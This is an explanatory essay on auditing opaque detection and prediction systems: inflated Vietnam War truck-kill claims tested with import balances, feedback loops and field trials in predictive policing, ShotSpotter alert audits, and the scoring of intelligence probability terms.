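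Often nobody saw the trucks that crews attacked. An Air Force general told reporters in 1971 that crews bombed a zone because the sensors could not locate each vehicle precisely. Colonel Thomas Mathews, one of the centre's last commanders, called the chance of placing bombs close enough to destroy the target "extremely small". Yet for the dry season of 1969–70, the Air Force credited the jets in Commando Bolt with destroying or damaging 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks, nearly one for every two attacks.

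The sensors also produced false alarms. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs set off the seismic ones. A targeting officer told Nalty's Air Force colleagues that voices on the acoustic tapes might be radio interference from an American airfield in Thailand or the Saigon police. North Vietnamese troops also confused the sensors by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees to fool those that detected human sweat and urine. They built truck parks full of wooden and canvas vehicles, and put cans of fuel inside wrecks so that strafing them would start a convincing fire.

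Even real trucks could inflate the traffic count, because the computers counted a truck again if it stopped for repairs or to load cargo and then drove on. Captain Eugene Taylor examined four nights of data from March 1971 and found that at most 59.5 percent of the passages recorded on any night were trucks the system had not already counted that night. The system also missed some traffic. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese were building one or two miles of new road a day, and in 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail undetected.

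### What counted as a destroyed truck

The Air Force called its campaigns against the trail Commando Hunt. Most of the traffic moved in the dry season, roughly November to May, and most of the claims came from those months.

| Dry season | Claimed destroyed | Claimed damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 | 1,653 | 6,009 |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 | 3,604 | 10,032 |
| 1970–71 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | 20,926 |
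| 1971–72 | – | – | 10,689 |

These totals include trucks that aircraft found without help from the ground sensors. By 1970–71 the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane fitted with cannon, infrared sensors and a night television camera, accounted for 12,741 of the claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published figures do not separate the trucks that Igloo White identified from the rest, so even an accurate total would not measure the sensor system's contribution.

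The counting rules changed during the campaign and differed between weapons. At first, a gunship crew could record a truck as destroyed if a single 20-mm shell stopped it, which Nalty calls a dubious standard, while a truck overturned by a bomb counted only as damaged. By November 1971, a truck had to explode or catch fire to count as destroyed. This rule was stricter, but a wreck with a can of fuel inside could still meet it. Claims fell by about half that season. The rule may have contributed, but the Air Force also had fewer aircraft, and cloud hid much of the traffic.

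Crews tried to document their claims on videotape, but fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the hits that gunship crews reported. Even a truck with a confirmed hit could be repairable. An evaluator should ask for a trial in which the same weapons fire at real trucks and mechanics then try to get them running. This is a form of the test with known answers, which comes later in the sequence.

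Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official who believed in the campaign, asked where the wrecked trucks were. He reckoned that photographs should have shown at least ten per mile of road and trail. His figure is about right if every claim was a permanent loss, since about 37,000 claims over the first three dry seasons, spread across about 3,300 miles of road, come to 11 per mile. Gunship crews replied that the North Vietnamese cleared wrecks away and repaired trucks very quickly. One pilot had seen an aerial photograph of someone changing a truck's punctured tyres less than an hour after an attack.

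### The truck balance

The number of trucks North Vietnam had at the end of a year must satisfy this equation:

*trucks at the end = trucks at the start + imports − permanent losses − trucks worn out*

Rearranging it gives the quantity in dispute:

*permanent losses = imports + any fall in the fleet − trucks worn out*

American intelligence kept a balance of this kind for a time, subtracting claimed kills from truck imports. Around the start of the first Commando Hunt campaign, analysts realised that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could build an estimated 50,000 trucks a month and easily replace any losses. In 1969 Air Force analysts tended to compare trucks killed with trucks sighted instead, although they still had detailed import figures. Given that supply, the change made strategic sense. But the sightings came from the Air Force's own crews and sensors, so the comparison could not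 expose errors that both figures shared.

According to Nalty, North Vietnam ordered about 5,600 trucks in 1971 and had obtained about that many each year since the campaigns began. Sullivan saw no sign that it was running short of trucks. If the fleet stayed about the same size, permanent losses and worn-out trucks together came to about 5,600 a year. The Air Force's claimed total for the 1970–71 dry season alone was nearly four times that.

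A shrinking fleet cannot explain the gap either. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air campaign until 1968, later said claims had at times been twice the truck inventory. If he meant 1970–71, the inventory would have been about 10,000. Destroying all those trucks and a full year's imports would give 15,600 permanent losses, about 5,300 fewer than claimed.

So at least a quarter of the claims that season, and probably far more, were not permanent losses. Every report could still have been honest, because crews could hit the same truck again after mechanics repaired it. The invented example below shows how this could happen over a year with a fleet of 10,000 trucks.

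| Event in the year | Trucks |
|---|---|
| In the fleet at the start | 10,000 |
| Imported | + 5,600 |
| Stopped by air attack, 20,000 times in all | − 20,000 |
| Repaired and returned to the road | + 16,000 |
| Worn out | − 1,600 |
| In the fleet at the end | 10,000 |

Here the crews truthfully report 20,000 hits, twice the number of trucks. Only 4,000 of those hits cause a permanent loss, and the enemy finishes the year with as many trucks as it had at the start.

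An operator may defend its figures with this explanation, but it can then no longer count each claim as one truck fewer or assume that a full load of cargo was lost with each truck. Sullivan accepted the first point and proposed that "destroyed/damaged" should mean "disabled". He argued that a disabled truck burdened the enemy more than a destroyed one, because it needed repair and North Vietnam had to keep spare trucks to cover for it. That is plausible for a truck that spends a month in a workshop, but much less so for one that needs a new tyre.

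The CIA's estimate of truck losses was lower. *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), a memorandum the agency sent to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, put "effective truck losses" at 24 a day in the 1969–70 dry season and 4 a day in the following wet season. At the dry-season rate, losses would total about 4,300 trucks over the 181-day campaign, or about 5,100 over the full 212 days from November to May. Both totals are around half of the 10,032 trucks the Air Force claimed and below the 5,600 imported.

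The two agencies were probably counting different things. The CIA memorandum does not define "effective", and the Air Force total includes damaged trucks that may have been back in use within days. The CIA also took its figure from data on bombing results rather than making a separate count. It said these data came mainly from pilot reports and had wide margins of error.

### The Air Force historian's defence

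The best defence of the claims also relies on import figures. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He concluded that the two numbers did not differ so grossly as to discredit the claims at first sight.

Mark was comparing imports only with trucks destroyed, leaving out those damaged, so this does not contradict a claim nearly four times the level of imports. The claims for the first three dry seasons come to about 20,800 trucks destroyed, against about 16,800 imported over three years. Given how uncertain both figures are, "rough correspondence" is a fair description. Critics who compared the combined total of destroyed and damaged trucks with the size of the fleet made the discrepancy look larger than it was.

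The match between claimed losses and imports is weaker support for the claims than it appears. Imports also had to replace trucks that wore out on jungle roads or were lost elsewhere, so permanent losses in Laos should have been well below imports unless the fleet was shrinking. Claims of destroyed trucks also more than doubled between 1968–69 and 1970–71, while imports stayed at about the same level. And Hanoi may have bought trucks for reasons other than replacing losses, such as preparing an offensive. Mark said that the match did not prove the claims valid, but it does rebut the charge that they were absurd.

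The outside totals were also uncertain, because nobody had counted North Vietnam's trucks directly and the American embassy's estimate of the fleet relied on intelligence that had its own errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that operations staff tended to claim too much and intelligence staff tended to validate too little. An evaluator should therefore put a range on the outside total and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends. If all 20,926 trucks claimed were permanent losses and the fleet stayed the same size, imports would have had to be almost four times the estimate. The claim of 4,356 trucks destroyed in 1968–69 was already below the estimate.

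### Why a fixed discount fails

Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in April 1971 that most US officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the doubtful claims by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that discounted them by 75 percent. A claim of 20,000 trucks would fall to 14,000 under the first discount and 5,000 under the second.

The balance can test both. The last column below shows the smallest discount that would bring each season's claims down to 5,600 permanent losses, assuming the fleet stayed the same size and no trucks wore out.

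| Dry season | Total claimed | After 30% discount | After 75% discount | Smallest discount that fits imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,009 | 4,206 | 1,502 | 7% |
| 1969–70 | 10,032 | 7,022 | 2,508 | 44% |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 | 14,648 | 5,232 | 73% |

A 30 percent discount is enough for the first season but far too small for the third. The 75 percent discount fits every season, but a 90 percent discount would too, so the fit is not evidence that 75 percent is correct. If 75 percent was correct for 1970–71, it may have excluded thousands of real successes two years earlier.

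A fixed discount assumes that the share of false or temporary successes stays constant, but there were good reasons for it to change on the trail. Gunships made about a third of the claims in 1969–70 and about three-fifths a year later. Their crews watched trucks through infrared sensors and television cameras, while a jet pilot might see only flashes in the dark, so there is no reason to expect both groups to make the same errors. The counting rules also changed. North Vietnamese mechanics may have become faster at repairs too, which would have raised the number of hits per truck without any change in reporting.

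Discounting also leaves the trend as the operator reported it. Claims rose about three and a half times between 1968–69 and 1970–71, and they rise by the same factor after a cut of 30 or 75 percent. If looser reporting caused the rise, the discounted series will show the same false improvement, and it may be more persuasive because someone appears to have corrected it. Crews who know headquarters will cut their claims also have a reason to claim more.

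A discount is defensible when someone has checked a random sample of claims from the same period, with separate results for each weapon and counting rule. The evaluator should repeat the sample whenever the period, weapon or counting rule changes. Without a sample, reporting the limits set by the balance is better than picking a percentage.

### What still reached South Vietnam

The campaign was meant to keep supplies out of South Vietnam. General David Jones, who had been vice commander of the air campaign, pointed out that it could have succeeded completely without destroying a single truck. The total that most closely measures its success is the tonnage of supplies that reached South Vietnam.

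Nobody could weigh the cargo, so analysts assigned a weight to each reported event. In the first campaign, a destroyed truck counted as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and a damaged one as 0.52 tons. In 1969–70, a southbound truck counted as one ton and a northbound one as empty. Every fire or secondary explosion at a storage site counted as 750 pounds until 24 March 1970 and 1,000 pounds after that. Any error in the truck claims carried over into the tonnage.

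Before the last campaign, Air Force planners totaled the figures for the previous four campaigns, from November 1969 to October 1971, and found that they did not balance.

| Supplies on the trail | Tons |
|---|---|
| Entered southern Laos | 135,360 |
| Claimed destroyed | 99,494 |
| Consumed by people running and defending the trail | 53,304 |
| Reached South Vietnam or Cambodia | 15,290 |
| Total destroyed, consumed or delivered | 168,088 |

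The Air Force had accounted for nearly 33,000 tons more than it thought had entered. Unless the North Vietnamese had begun with an enormous hidden stockpile and used it up, at least one figure was wrong. All the figures came from the operator, so comparing them tested only whether they were consistent. Evaluators should still make this comparison, because it takes little effort and inconsistent figures must include an error.

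The planners deserve credit for finding the problem and calling the destruction figure "questionable", but their remedy was weaker. They cut the figure for tonnage destroyed by more than a third, roughly the amount needed to make the columns balance. They then took reassurance from a similar estimate by the surveillance centre in Thailand, even though it relied on the same sensors and also subtracted the trucks that crews reported destroyed.

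The Air Force's own figures also show how a campaign can destroy a large share of the enemy's supplies and still let enough through. For 1969–70, it estimated that 66,196 tons started down the trail and that air attacks destroyed 31,954, or nearly half. It estimated that 18,976 tons reached enemy forces in South Vietnam, about 105 tons a day over the campaign. A year earlier, its analysts had estimated that those forces needed 43 tons a day for normal activity. If both estimates were right, the forces were receiving more than twice what they needed.

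For 1970–71 the Air Force reported a much better result: only 11.7 percent of the supplies got through. Momyer later estimated that about a quarter did. He still considered the campaign effective, noting that the enemy launched no major attack in the spring of 1971, when departing American troops left South Vietnam most exposed. There is other evidence of shortages. A communist officer who served south of Da Nang in 1969 remembered that his men had nothing to eat.

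The CIA attributed such shortages mainly to events inside South Vietnam, including allied ground operations. North Vietnam had also lost its supply route through a Cambodian port in 1970. It may also have been saving its strength until more Americans had left, in which case the spring of 1971 would have been quiet whether or not the bombing worked. Pentagon reviewers could not decide whether the quiet was due to shortage or deliberate delay. Nalty concludes that the campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

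In the autumn of 1971, the Air Force planners used their corrected figures to predict that enemy stockpiles could support only about a month of sustained combat, and that North Vietnam could not markedly increase its main-force activity while the Americans withdrew. At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. The invasion showed that the planners had badly underestimated what North Vietnam could do. It is not a measure of how much the trail had delivered, because part of the invasion force came directly across the border between the two Vietnams.

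## Separating prediction from its effects in predictive policing audits

The truck balance was useful because North Vietnam's imports did not depend on where American aircraft dropped their sensors. Some outside records do depend on the system being evaluated. If a system's output decides where people look, whatever they find there goes into the files, and the operator may later use those files to train or test the system. An evaluator's third step is to check for this feedback loop. The basic test is to ask, for each kind of record that seems to confirm the system, whether anyone would have made it if the system had never run.

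Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from audits of predictive policing. American police have used prediction software since at least 2011, and outsiders have checked it with several research designs, some of which would also work on a secret system.

### Predicting places and predicting people

Place-based software ranks locations. PredPol, which took the name Geolitica in 2021, marks boxes about 500 feet on a side where it expects a certain type of crime during a shift of about 12 hours. Its model treats crimes like earthquakes, in that each one raises the risk of "aftershocks" in the same place for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a region as:

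*rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θωe^(−ωt)*

Here *t* is the time since each incident, θ is the expected number of further incidents that each incident triggers under the model, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. The model's only input is the police's own record of past incidents.

Person-based systems rank people, and a Los Angeles programme called LASER did so by giving them points for their history with the police. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) lists the rules: five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for each recent violent-crime arrest or gun incident, and one for each "quality police contact", which meant a stop whose record mentioned a gun. Officers received bulletins about the top scorers as people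 to seek out. Any qualifying stop that followed added another point, so the scoring rule contained a feedback loop. The department later proposed dropping both contacts and gang membership from the selection process.

Both kinds of system use police records as a proxy for crime. Ensign and colleagues distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Owners usually report a stolen car regardless of where officers patrol, but drug possession mostly enters police records when an officer finds it. Reported incidents are therefore the better measure of crime, but victims in the United States reported less than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Arrests are a less direct measure of crime because they also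 depend on whom officers suspect.

### How one extra record can grow

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. By chance, the police files hold 11 past incidents for District A and 10 for District B. Every day the software sends the patrol to the district with more records, and the officers find and record 10 incidents there. Nobody patrols the other district, so it gains no new records.

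| After | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 day | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 10 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 30 days | 311 | 10 | 97% |

The software predicted crime in District A on 30 days, and officers found it there on all 30. The operator could truthfully report a hit rate of 100 percent, and an auditor who compared the predictions with the files would confirm it. If District B had started with the extra record, the same software would have scored 100 percent by sending every patrol to B.

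Now suppose that residents of each district also report 5 incidents a day. After 30 days the files hold 461 records for A and 160 for B, so A's share is 74 percent, which is closer to the true half but still far from it. If the auditor counts only the residents' reports, each district gains 150 and the difference disappears.

Real patrol rules are usually less extreme than "always go where records are higher". In the model that Ensign and colleagues analyse, an officer picks a district at random each day, with odds that match the records so far. When both districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts, rather than at half. Under their result, starting counts of 11 and 10 give A a final share between about 42 and 63 percent roughly two times in three. The error is much milder than in the table, but the records never come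 to reflect the equal crime rates.

A small real difference between districts strengthens the feedback loop. If a visit has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, and the model learns only from incidents that patrols discover, it eventually sends every patrol to the second district.

Mixing in residents' reports limits the damage, and their formula shows by how much. The share of patrols that the lower-crime district ends up with is:

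*x = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − sk]*

where *s* is that district's true share of crime and *k* is the weighted total of reported crime divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime. They used estimates of daily drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, where a fair division would send 56.7 percent of patrols to the busier area. With discovered incidents alone, the model sends 100 percent there. With both kinds of incident weighted equally, *s* is 0.433 and *k* is about 7.5, so the busier area gets about 60 percent. The authors emphasise that reports never remove the error completely. In this example, though, they remove most of it, as long as residents in both areas report crime at the true rate, which the model assumes.

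The same paper corrects for this by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose patrols spend 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and find 10 incidents a day in either district. They record 900 incidents in A and 100 in B. Discarding 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's leaves 90 each, which correctly shows equal crime. The correction works only if officers sometimes visit both districts. In the table above, no patrol ever enters B, so incidents there go unrecorded and no calculation can recover them.

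Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already tested the loop on real records in a 2016 study, which Lum summarised in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public-health surveys. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they added the incidents that the extra patrols would discover, the predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

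The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol answers such criticism by saying its software uses no data on race. This does not address the loop, which needs only locations. A better objection is that the study involved no live predictions and covered a type of crime that police mostly discover themselves. Los Angeles used PredPol for car theft and theft from cars, where owners' reports should weaken the loop considerably. The simulation shows that the loop can happen, but not how large it was in any city that used the product.

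Patrols can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a burglar sees officers in a marked box and leaves, the files show no burglary. A high hit rate in patrolled boxes may therefore come from extra searching, and a low one from deterrence. To assess the predictions themselves, the evaluator has to know which ones someone acted on.

### Los Angeles: unreliable records of use

The Los Angeles inspector general tried to find that out. The police department measured how long officers spent in marked boxes, calling this time "dosage", and compared it with crime. From 2017 to 2018, recorded time in PredPol boxes rose 41 percent and vehicle crime fell 3 percent.

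This apparent modest success is doubtful because the department's two systems for recording hours disagreed. For 2018, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the second recorded 901. In the Harbor area, they recorded 9 and 373. One system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and when they left, and the other used satellite positioning in the cars. In January 2019, the cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74 percent of these lasted less than a minute. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility.

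The LASER zones had a similar problem. Parked, out-of-service cars accounted for 51 percent of the 138,498 hours recorded there in 2018. Staff had drawn three of the zones around police facilities, and cars parked at these facilities may have accounted for up to a third of the total hours. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. In the first quarter, time in the zones was 23 percent higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2 percent lower. In the fourth quarter, time in the zones was 17 percent lower than a year earlier, but violent crime was 9 percent lower. The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures. That caution is fair because the review could not reliably measure the use of the programmes or rule out other causes.

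Justice & Security Strategies, the department's research partner, had earlier evaluated LASER much more favourably. It credited LASER with cutting homicides in the first district to use it from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm compared violent crime there with violent crime in 18 other districts, which is better than a before-and-after count. But it had also helped to design LASER, and it was paid about $413,000 under its contract, out of the roughly $900,000 spent from the programme's grants.

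The review also found that LASER's aim had changed over time, from arresting chronic offenders to deterring them. An arrest counts as a success under the first aim and arguably as a failure under the second. Before looking at results, evaluators should make the operator choose one aim, since otherwise almost any outcome can count in the programme's favour.

Seven months after the review, the department announced changes to PredPol. The police chief, Michel Moore, said the department needed location-based strategies and disagreed that the programme unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods, according to Government Technology.

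### Chicago: a list that led to arrests

Chicago's police department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List in March 2013. The first version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted people who had been arrested with that person and later killed, as well as people who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees and later killed. Commanders received the names with little guidance on how to use them, and most just told officers to contact the people listed.

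In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) of RAND, an American research institute, examined the following year. The police would not choose names at random, so the researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They started with 17,754 people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim, then gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed group in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. They could do this because staff had left some high scorers off the list. The method adjusts for differences recorded in the files, but not for what officers knew and never wrote down.

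People on the list were about as likely as the matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police said this was because officers looked at the list for suspects after a shooting. If the department had graded its list by later arrests for shootings, the list would have appeared to identify dangerous people, partly because officers had used it to decide whom to investigate. There were only 9 such arrests among people on the list and 5 in the comparison group, and the researchers could not fully rule out that the programme had provoked more shootings, though they found no sign of that in interviews or in the other outcomes.

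The list also shows that a prediction can be far better than chance and still be of little use. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, 3 were on the list, so its recall was 0.7 percent. Of the 426 people on the list, those 3 were killed, so its precision was also 0.7 percent. Yet a person on the list was 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. All three figures are correct, but an operator would naturally report the last one because it makes the list look most effective.

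The study also found that monthly homicides citywide fell by about 3.9 after the list came out, a statistically significant drop. But when the researchers repeated the calculation using each of the six previous months as a false start date, every one gave a larger drop, so homicides had already been falling before the list existed. This placebo test takes an afternoon and is worth running on any claim that results improved after a system was introduced.

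The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the model, later reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. An evaluator would need to know whether "involved" included arrests. If it did, police attention to people on the list could have led to arrests that counted as correct predictions.

### Two randomised trials with different answers

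Random assignment deals with most of the problems in Los Angeles and Chicago. If officers use the software in randomly chosen areas, other influences on crime should balance out on average, so a lasting difference between those areas and the rest is good evidence that the software caused it.

PredPol's founders ran the most favourable test. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, officers were randomly given locations from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's research guide, classes the trial as single-blind, which normally means that the participants, here the officers, did not know which source they had. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the algorithm's locations as in the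 analysts'.

The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent, but official summaries differ on what that reduction is measured against. CrimeSolutions describes it as the reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol compared with patrols that analysts directed. The Los Angeles inspector general describes it as a reduction in expected crime, twice that achieved by the analysts' patrols. Anyone quoting the figure should first check the comparison in the paper itself.

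This is still the strongest evidence in the software's favour. The founders compared it with a serious alternative, and they measured burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims have their own reasons to report. Their financial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the trial, but it does not invalidate the random assignment. A more practical concern is that the result may not describe ordinary use. The effect depends on minutes of patrol, so it is weak evidence about a department whose officers mostly spent less than one minute in each box.

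A follow-up study found no statistically significant difference in the proportion of minority suspects among those arrested when officers used the algorithm and when they relied on analysts who worked from the same department's crime history. This is evidence that the algorithm added no detectable bias relative to the analysts, but both could have been biased.

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) reached a less favourable result, finding no statistical evidence that crime fell more in districts with predictions during a seven-month trial in 2012. The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and paired six districts. In each pair, one randomly chosen district received maps of blocks where the model predicted property crime, while the other used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups received overtime money for special patrols.

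The predictions may still have been useful, because the trial could have detected only a large effect. With three pairs, the treated district would do better in all three by chance one time in eight, so counting which district did better could never meet the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. RAND used monthly crime counts, which carry more information, but those counts were low and varied widely.

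The districts also used the maps differently. Two districts under the same commander put in 4,062 officer hours together, while the third put in 1,172. Planned monthly meetings on a common strategy never took place, and the hours fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. In the first four months, crime in the first two districts was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts, but this difference disappeared as the hours fell. Supporters can argue that the method works when officers apply it, and sceptics can argue that extra police work reduces crime whatever map officers carry. The trial's results can't distinguish between these explanations because effort and predictions changed together.

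### Plainfield: predictions that nobody used

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software and, according to officials, never used it to direct patrols. This made the town an accidental test of prediction alone. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how its journalists matched old predictions with later crime reports:

1. They took 23,760 predictions for February to December 2018 from an unsecured online server.
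2. They removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit, leaving 23,631.
3. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in that box during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on a side, which favoured the software.

Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

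These low hit rates mostly reflect how many predictions the software made. Plainfield recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the period, while the software made 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of them. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the hit rate would have been only 2.4 percent. Recall, the share of crimes that the software predicted, is more informative. The software predicted 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults, 8 of 116 burglaries, and 34 of 336 crimes of all the types it covered, or 10 percent. Judging whether 10 percent is good would also require knowing what share of the town and the day the boxes covered. The Markup thought the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

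The hit rate again depends heavily on the counting rule. It rises from under half a percent to 18 percent if any reported crime in the box counts as a match, whatever its type. Plainfield's files included alerts from gunshot sensors, so under the looser rule one automated system's alert could count as a match for another's prediction.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings. It had earlier told the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software might not be particularly effective in places with little crime. That is a reasonable defence for a town of 54,000 people, but the company sold its software to such towns. Its website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery 10 feet from a predicted spot. A program that makes 80 predictions a day will sometimes be that close by chance, even if it is nearly worthless.

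The Plainfield test measured whether the predictions came true, but it could not show whether acting on them would have prevented any crime. It also relied on crime reports, so it missed unreported crimes.

### Gunshot alerts that serve as their own evidence

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, says it is 97 percent accurate, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Questions Raised About Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection*. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those.

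The report's 9.1 percent rate is the share of all alerts, but its wording pairs that figure with the smaller total, which counts only alerts with a recorded outcome. Dividing by the smaller total gives 10.9 percent, a small difference.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the audit treats the other alerts as false, and argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. The first point is right, because people who fire a gun may leave before the police arrive and officers may miss a cartridge case in the dark, so 9 percent is not the system's precision. The second is circular, like the F-117 wing's defence of its unfilmed hits, because the alert is the thing under test. Neither figure shows how often the alerts are right. The audit's 9 percent measures how often officers found something, and the company's 97 percent depends on its rule for counting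 an alert as wrong. The evaluator should ask for that rule, because few errors would be counted if an alert was considered correct unless a police force complained. Firing guns at known times and places would give a clearer answer.

### What each design can establish

| Design | Example | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shreveport, the founders' trial | Did using the system change the outcome? | Needs many units and consistent use |
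| Matched comparison | Chicago's list | Did listed people fare differently from similar people? | Hidden differences between the groups |
| Before-and-after comparison | Los Angeles patrol time | Did crime change as use changed? | Cannot rule out other causes |
| Old predictions against later records | Plainfield | Did unused predictions come true? | Cannot show the effect of acting on them |
| Follow-up of alerts | Chicago gunshot alerts | How often did officers find evidence? | Finding nothing does not prove a false alarm |

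All of these designs, even those with random assignment, need an outcome that the system's users do not produce themselves. If a randomly chosen half of the districts gets extra officers and the evaluator counts drug arrests, those districts will show more arrests, and the operator may present this as proof that the software finds crime. Victims' reports of burglary or car theft are a much safer measure. They can still change if seeing more police makes people more willing to report, so it is useful to check them against a survey that asks residents about crimes they suffered.

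Governments have often abandoned or restricted predictive policing without first establishing whether it was accurate. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in spring 2020 after years of local opposition, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The article does not prohibit place-based prediction, and the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

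### Which designs work on a secret system

Random assignment works well in secret because it needs no public records. An intelligence agency could give the software's markings to a random half of its image analysts and withhold them from the rest. A separate team that did not know which analysts had the markings could then grade everyone's conclusions against later evidence. The agency should use dozens of analysts or hundreds of cases, since a trial with three teams on each side would be too small, as Shreveport's was.

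Operators will object that withholding useful output could lead to deaths. That argument is strong only once the system has been shown to be useful. Even then, auditors can often avoid the problem, because most agencies receive more alerts than they can follow up. If staff can examine only 50 of 200 similar alerts, they can choose the 50 at random and still examine as many as they otherwise would have.

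An agency can also reproduce the Plainfield test deliberately. Before deployment, it runs the system for a few months, stores each prediction with its date, and withholds them all from the people who would act on them. It then compares the predictions with what happened. This works for events that are recorded whether or not the system predicts them, such as rockets landing on a base or crimes reported by victims. It fails for hidden launchers, which are recorded only if someone looks in the right place. For those, the evaluator also needs to check a random sample of places the system did not flag.

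Once a system is in use, the evaluator depends on a log of who saw each output, when, and what they did next. The Los Angeles case shows that this log also needs testing. The evaluator can do a quick check by comparing two independent records of the same activity, such as flight plans and aircraft positions, before using either to explain results.

Outsiders can rarely match old predictions to later records without the operator's help. The Markup needed the predictions, which it found by accident, and the crime reports and patrol records, which it got from the police. Of the 38 forces in its original investigation, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data. For a secret system, someone inside usually has to do the matching, which is possible only if the operator has kept the original outputs. Before the system is first used, an evaluator should therefore ask for a dated archive that staff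 cannot edit and that includes outputs nobody acted on.

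## Scoring intelligence judgments against later events

An archive of old outputs is useful only if someone can score them later. Nobody can score "the group may step up its activity", because almost any outcome would fit it. The fourth step is therefore to record each judgment as a specific claim with a deadline and a probability, and to score it once the answer is clear. The claim can be about the future or the present, such as whether a building holds centrifuges, as long as the answer eventually comes out.

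Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good those forecasts are.

### Words that hide the forecast

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 percent. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had also agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

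Kent proposed a table that tied a few phrases to odds, and colleagues whom he called the "poets" resisted it as false precision. A later CIA survey, which Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. The current American rule is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It gives analysts seven terms:

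| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The standard also requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. The "low confidence" rating in the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 assessment of Iran's nuclear sites described the agency's evidence and cannot be converted into a probability.

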